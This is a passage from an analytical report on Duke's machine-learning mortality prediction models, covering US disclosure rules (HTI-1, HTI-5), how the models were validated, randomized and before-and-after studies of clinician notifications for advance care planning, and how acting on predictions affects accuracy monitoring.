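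The label later influenced US regulation. From January 1, 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 required developers of certified health record software to disclose 31 "source attributes" of predictive tools. The requirement covered tools supplied as part of the certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the attributes, including the developer, the funding source, the intended and out-of-scope uses, and the training and test data.

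The Duke institute reports that the HTI-1 rule cites its label multiple times. The institute updated its template to comply with the rule and lets anyone adapt it, even commercially. The new version, *Model Facts* (Duke Institute for Health Innovation, 2025), has fields for a clinical trial, a clinical impact evaluation, the funding source and who did the external testing. The mortality label has none of these fields. The first two would show clinicians whether anyone had tested the model's effect on care as well as its accuracy.

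The federal requirement will last just under two years. In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, the agency responsible for HTI-1, finalized a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. It removes the source attributes and the developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule's main effective date is December 28, 2026 (*Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency), so the disclosure requirement still applies in early December.

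Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes the agency's reasons, which were that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and a federal nondiscrimination rule. The original proposal had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

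Low readership is a serious objection to a label meant for doctors at the bedside. But HTI-1 let developers put the information behind a link or several clicks, so clinicians' failure to open it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a one-page label displayed beside the score.

Most public commenters opposed the removal, and some argued that the main readers of the disclosures are the hospital staff who buy, approve and monitor these tools. In a February letter, the California Attorney General (2026) compared them to nutrition labels and argued that they can show whether a system might produce biased results. These arguments apply more to the approval committees that Sendak and colleagues proposed than to frontline clinicians, the label's original audience.

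Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to do their own monitoring of the tools. The disclosure requirement probably never covered Duke's mortality model, because Duke built the model itself rather than receiving it with certified software. Hospitals that build their own models can still use the label voluntarily.

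## What happened when clinicians received the predictions

The predictions that Duke later sent to doctors came from a rebuilt model, which the Duke institute (DIHI) describes in an online fact sheet. The team built it with LightGBM, another package for boosted decision trees, and gave it close to 1,000 features instead of 195. Many of the features cover medical history that the 2020 model left out, such as diagnoses, procedures and hospital stays in the past year. The team trained it on adult admissions to all three Duke hospitals from 2015 to 2018. Separate versions predict death during the stay, within 30 days of admission and within six months.

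DIHI tested all three versions on patients from 2019:

| Outcome | Death rate | AUROC | AUPRC | PPV at 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death during the stay | 2.4% | 0.87 | 0.22 | 18% |
| Death within 30 days | 4.7% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 29% |
| Death within six months | 11.3% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 48% |

AUPRC and PPV rise down the table mainly because more patients die over a longer period. The three versions rank patients about equally well, as measured by AUROC. Death during the stay is the only outcome that both models predict, and the successor's AUROC for it is within the range the 2020 model achieved without using any medical history. History may therefore add little to that prediction, although the two models scored different patients.

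DIHI also ran the 30-day version silently from April 15 to August 11, 2020. It reached an AUROC of 0.86 and an AUPRC of 0.31, close to the 2019 results. The silent run is a stronger test than the 2019 one because the team used data from after the training period to decide when to stop training, and it is unclear from the fact sheet whether those data were separate from the 2019 test data.

While building the successor model, the team always got better results on randomly held-out patients from the training years than on later patients. The 2020 model's AUPRC was also lower in 2018 than in 2014–2015, so that drop was probably not due to chance.

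Unlike the 2020 model's output, the successor's scores are not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.25 does not mean a 25% risk. Duke sorts the scores into medium, high and critical risk. *Utilizing a machine learning mortality model to increase serious illness conversations* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2022), an interim report on the later randomized trial, gives 0.252 and 0.561 as positive predictive values (PPVs), but the fact sheet lists them as the score cutoffs for medium 30-day risk and high six-month risk. *Machine Learning for Targeted Advance Care Planning in Cancer Patients* (Patel, Mara and colleagues, 2024) reports a PPV of 28.8% at the 0.252 cutoff.

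### Whether the 2020 tests still apply

Patel and colleagues describe the successor as validated across several Duke hospitals and cite the 2020 study. Walter, Ma and colleagues (2024) also cite that study in *Quality Improvement Study Using a Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction Model Notification* and call the successor a validated tool. But the 2020 study tested a model with different software, inputs and training data. It shows that Duke's records contain enough information to rank patients by risk, and that the team could run such a model on live data. It doesn't show how accurate the successor is, and it has no results for deaths within 30 days or six months, the outcomes Duke used to choose patients for general medicine notifications.

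The only evidence for the successor's accuracy comes from DIHI's own tests. These provide only temporal validation, because Hospitals B and C, previously external test sites, supplied training data for the successor. DIHI reports no tests outside the three hospitals.

Walter and colleagues date the first notifications to November 18, 2019, but DIHI reports results from a silent run between April and August 2020, when doctors on general medicine were already getting notifications. The six-month test used about eight months of 2019 data with full follow-up, so DIHI probably did it around February 2020, also after the first notifications. The early notifications may have come from a previous version, or the silent run may have tested a new hourly version alongside the one in use. If doctors were acting on the same scores, the 2020 run was not silent.

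### Three studies of notifications

Duke first planned to use the model to choose patients for palliative care consultations. On general medicine, it instead notified the doctors already treating the patient, which put less strain on the small palliative care team. A staff member removed unsuitable patients from the model's list and sent each remaining patient's doctor a page and an email. The message suggested advance care planning, which means discussing and recording what treatment a patient would want if seriously ill or near death. Doctors also got a note template with prompts about the patient's goals, fears, understanding of the illness and choice of someone to make decisions for them.

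Walter and colleagues compared general medicine patients before and after notifications began. Patel and colleagues did the same on a unit for patients with solid tumors, where the notification was an email. The only randomized evidence comes from Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning*. They randomly assigned 70 attending physicians (the senior doctors responsible for patients) to receive notifications or not, from September 2021 to December 2022. All three studies counted how many high-risk patients had an advance care planning note:

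| Study | Patients without and with notifications | Had a note without notifications | Had a note with notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter and colleagues, before and after | 197 and 282 hospitalizations | 6.0% | 56.5% in the final months |
| Patel and colleagues, before and after | 88 and 77 patients | 2.3% | 80.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, randomized: note by the assigned physician | 138 and 176 patients | 19.6% | 34.7% |
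| Ma and colleagues, randomized: note by any clinician | 138 and 176 patients | 42.8% | 52.8% |

Of the 41 general medicine doctors surveyed, 20 responded. Nineteen of them agreed that the system identified the right patients, and 14 wanted to keep it. The doctors received an average of 4.3 notifications each over the whole period analyzed, so the workload was light.

### Why the randomized effect was smaller

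A before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of the notifications from the effects of the many other changes at Duke during the same period. In 2020 the health system began a campaign of templates, training, reminders and dashboards. Casarett, Lakis and colleagues (2022) report in *Goal-Concordant Care* that, among seriously ill patients who died, 3% had a documented conversation before the campaign and half did by May 2022.

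Hospital doctors also had a financial reason to write notes. *Implementation of a Hospital Medicine Departmental Level Physician Incentive for Promoting Documentation* (Walter, Acker and colleagues, 2024) describes a payment, introduced in January 2021, for documenting these conversations. The share of all hospital medicine stays with a note rose from 1.3% in 2019 to 14.6% in 2021 and 20.7% in 2023. The department cares for about 190 patients on a typical day, so the 2021 share probably amounts to more than a thousand stays with a note. The model flagged only a few hundred general medicine stays a year, so notifications can't directly account for most of those notes.

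The baseline on general medicine may also be artificially low. Walter and colleagues measured documentation by searching for the note template, which the department created only in August 2019, seven months into the baseline period. If the search missed notes in other formats, part of the rise from 6.0% to 56.5% reflects doctors switching to the template. Once notifications began, the study also excluded patients who left or were about to leave before staff could screen them. The baseline group still included such patients, who had little time for the conversation.

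Random assignment avoids these problems because both groups of physicians worked in the same months, under the same campaign and incentive. In the trial, 42.8% of patients whose physician received no notification still had a note. When notes by any clinician are counted in both studies, the difference was 10 percentage points between the trial's groups, compared with about 50 in the general medicine study.

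That 10-point difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 2.13). Given the control group's rate of 42.8%, the interval corresponds to 38% to 61% of patients having a note when notifications were sent. The trial therefore can't rule out either no effect or a fairly large one. It enrolled 314 patients, fewer than the 360 the team had expected.

The effect on the assigned physicians' own notes is clearer (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.16 to 3.59) and amounts to about one extra note for every seven patients. Some of these may have replaced notes a colleague would have written, since the share of patients with a note only from someone else was 18.1% with notifications and 23.2% without. On the cancer unit, attending physicians wrote 19% of the notes and social workers wrote 26%. It probably matters little to a patient which clinician writes the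 note, so the result for any clinician is more important.

The trial could still understate the effect notifications would have at a hospital that had never used them. General medicine doctors at Duke had received them until April 2021, five months before the trial, and some in the control group may have kept habits they formed then. Doctors in the control group also worked alongside colleagues who were receiving notifications.

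On the cancer unit, every notification led to a note for the first three and a half months, but by August 2021 only 44.4% did. Patel and colleagues found no major staff changes that could explain the decline and suggest that clinicians may have tired of the notifications or come to trust them less. In a follow-up analysis of the trial, *Physician Characteristics Associated With Advance Care Planning After a Machine Learning-Based Nudge* (2025), Patel, Acker and colleagues examined whether physicians' training and practice patterns were related to their response.

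### Did more notes mean better care?

Much of the jump in notes, to 80.5%, probably came from recording conversations that were already taking place. Before notifications began on the cancer unit, only two of 88 patients had a note, yet 24 switched to a do-not-resuscitate order during their stay and 26 went to hospice. Doctors rarely make either change without talking to the patient or family. Even palliative care specialists, whose work centers on these conversations, had notes for just 4.1% of their patients.

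Recording the conversations is still useful because a doctor called to an emergency at night can look up what the patient wants. Duke's record system displays the notes in a banner that stays visible during later hospital stays, according to Duke Health's *ACP Provider Education* (2024). A note's usefulness depends on its content. *The Use of Templates for Documenting Advance Care Planning Conversations* (Schlichte, Setji and colleagues, 2023) examined notes from the general medicine project, and Patel and colleagues cite it as showing that content varied widely between templated and free-text notes.

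On the cancer unit, neither hospice referrals nor transfers to intensive care changed significantly, though one might expect more referrals or fewer transfers if the notifications improved care near the end of life. Do-not-resuscitate orders, readmissions and deaths didn't change significantly either. Hospice discharge rose from 29.5% to 37.7%, but the study was so small that the true change could be anything from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 23, so it doesn't show that notifications have no effect on hospice use.

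Walter and colleagues report that patients with a note were more likely than those without one to get a new do-not-resuscitate order (29.0% against 10.8%) and to go to hospice (22.2% against 12.6%). However, doctors may have chosen to talk to the patients who seemed closest to death. The study adjusted for measured differences but could not adjust for a doctor's impression of the patient. Among all patients in the study, the unadjusted rate of discharge to hospice fell from 16.2% before notifications to 13.8% after. That drop could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that more notes led to more hospice care.

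The same problem affects length of stay. Patients with a note stayed 9.7 days on average, compared with 7.6 for the others. Walter and colleagues suggest that doctors chose sicker patients. A longer stay also gives doctors more days on which to write a note, so the long stay can lead to the note rather than the reverse.

The randomized trial could settle some of this. Its registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Advance Care Planning Notifications in General Inpatient Medicine*, lists hospice discharge, do-not-resuscitate orders, palliative care consultations, readmissions and deaths among the outcomes. The published abstract also lists length of stay but gives figures only for documentation, and Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to it.

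Two studies from outside Duke, both summarized by Patel and colleagues, had similar results. Chi and colleagues (2023) notified clinicians about hospital patients with a high predicted risk of death within 30 days. Documented conversations increased substantially and more patients moved to less aggressive resuscitation orders, but length of stay, readmissions and deaths did not change. In a randomized trial by Manz and colleagues in outpatient cancer clinics, notifications led to more conversations and less cancer drug treatment near the end of life, but no difference in hospice enrollment or deaths in the hospital. Patel and colleagues suspect that a conversation during a final hospital stay often comes too late to change much.

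### The transitions project at Duke Raleigh

In one Duke project, a palliative care team met daily to review patients with a high predicted risk of death within 30 days. The team then contacted each patient's doctor and offered a "transitions of care toolkit", which included help with the conversation, documentation and education for the family. Bisset, Kamath and colleagues presented results from Duke Raleigh Hospital in *Using a Mortality Risk Predictor Model to Improve Advance Care Planning*, but the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's project page lists the hospital as Duke Regional.

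The team used the toolkit for 59 patients and identified another 42 between July and October 2021. The poster's summary suggests more hospice discharges and palliative care consultations, and fewer hospital deaths than expected, but it gives no comparison figures. Fewer hospital deaths would not necessarily mean that patients lived longer, because hospital mortality also falls when more patients leave for hospice and die there.

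### How acting on predictions affects later accuracy

DIHI tells clinicians not to use the successor model for admission decisions. The model's scores estimate the risk of death under standard care, and if clinicians use them to change a patient's care dramatically, "the model becomes invalid". The Model Facts label warned about intensive care for a related reason. DIHI's warning also affects later checks of the model's accuracy, because outcomes under changed care can't show whether a prediction for standard care was accurate.

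Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 29 would die within 30 days under usual care. If doctors respond with treatment that saves ten of them, 19 die and PPV falls from 29% to 19%. Someone monitoring the model would see its accuracy drop, even though the alerts had helped save ten lives. If the hospital then retrained the model on these patients, it would give similar patients lower scores because more of them had survived. Those patients might then get no alert and miss the treatment.

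The opposite error is more worrying, because if doctors gave up on flagged patients too early, the extra deaths would look like better accuracy.

Advance care planning is less likely to distort accuracy this much, because its main purpose isn't to prevent deaths. But it can change where patients die, and the in-hospital version doesn't count deaths after discharge, so successful conversations could make its predictions look wrong. In the cancer unit, deaths in the hospital fell from 12.5% to 6.5%, while deaths within 30 days of discharge rose from 40.9% to 48.1%. These changes fit this pattern, though they could be due to chance. The 30-day version is better for monitoring because it also counts deaths outside the hospital.

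A hospital can measure the model's accuracy more reliably by withholding notifications for a random group of patients and checking the predictions only in that group. The trial's control group could serve this purpose, but the interim report gives deaths only for both groups combined. Of the first 190 patients, 46 (24%) died within 30 days. This is a little below the 28.8% PPV at the medium cutoff, but the difference could be due to chance. The comparison is also rough because patients in the trial had to exceed the six-month cutoff too.

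Monitoring is important because the model is aging. Patel and colleagues report that it had no updates during their study, which ended in August 2021, so during the pandemic it scored patients using patterns learned before 2019. The patients it flags can also change if Duke applies it in new settings. In *Advance Care Planning Boosted with Machine Learning Models*, Jessica Ma, who led the trial, advises against using it for outpatients because the team developed and tested it on hospital patients.

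Duke appears to still use a model for this purpose. The cancer unit's notifications became automatic after August 2021, and in 2024 Patel and colleagues wrote that Duke was extending the system to other services and hospitals. Duke Health's *Survival Improvement Tactics*, an undated page that was online in June 2026, describes in the present tense how staff find high-risk patients with a machine learning model and discuss end-of-life care with them. The page doesn't give the model's version or current accuracy.
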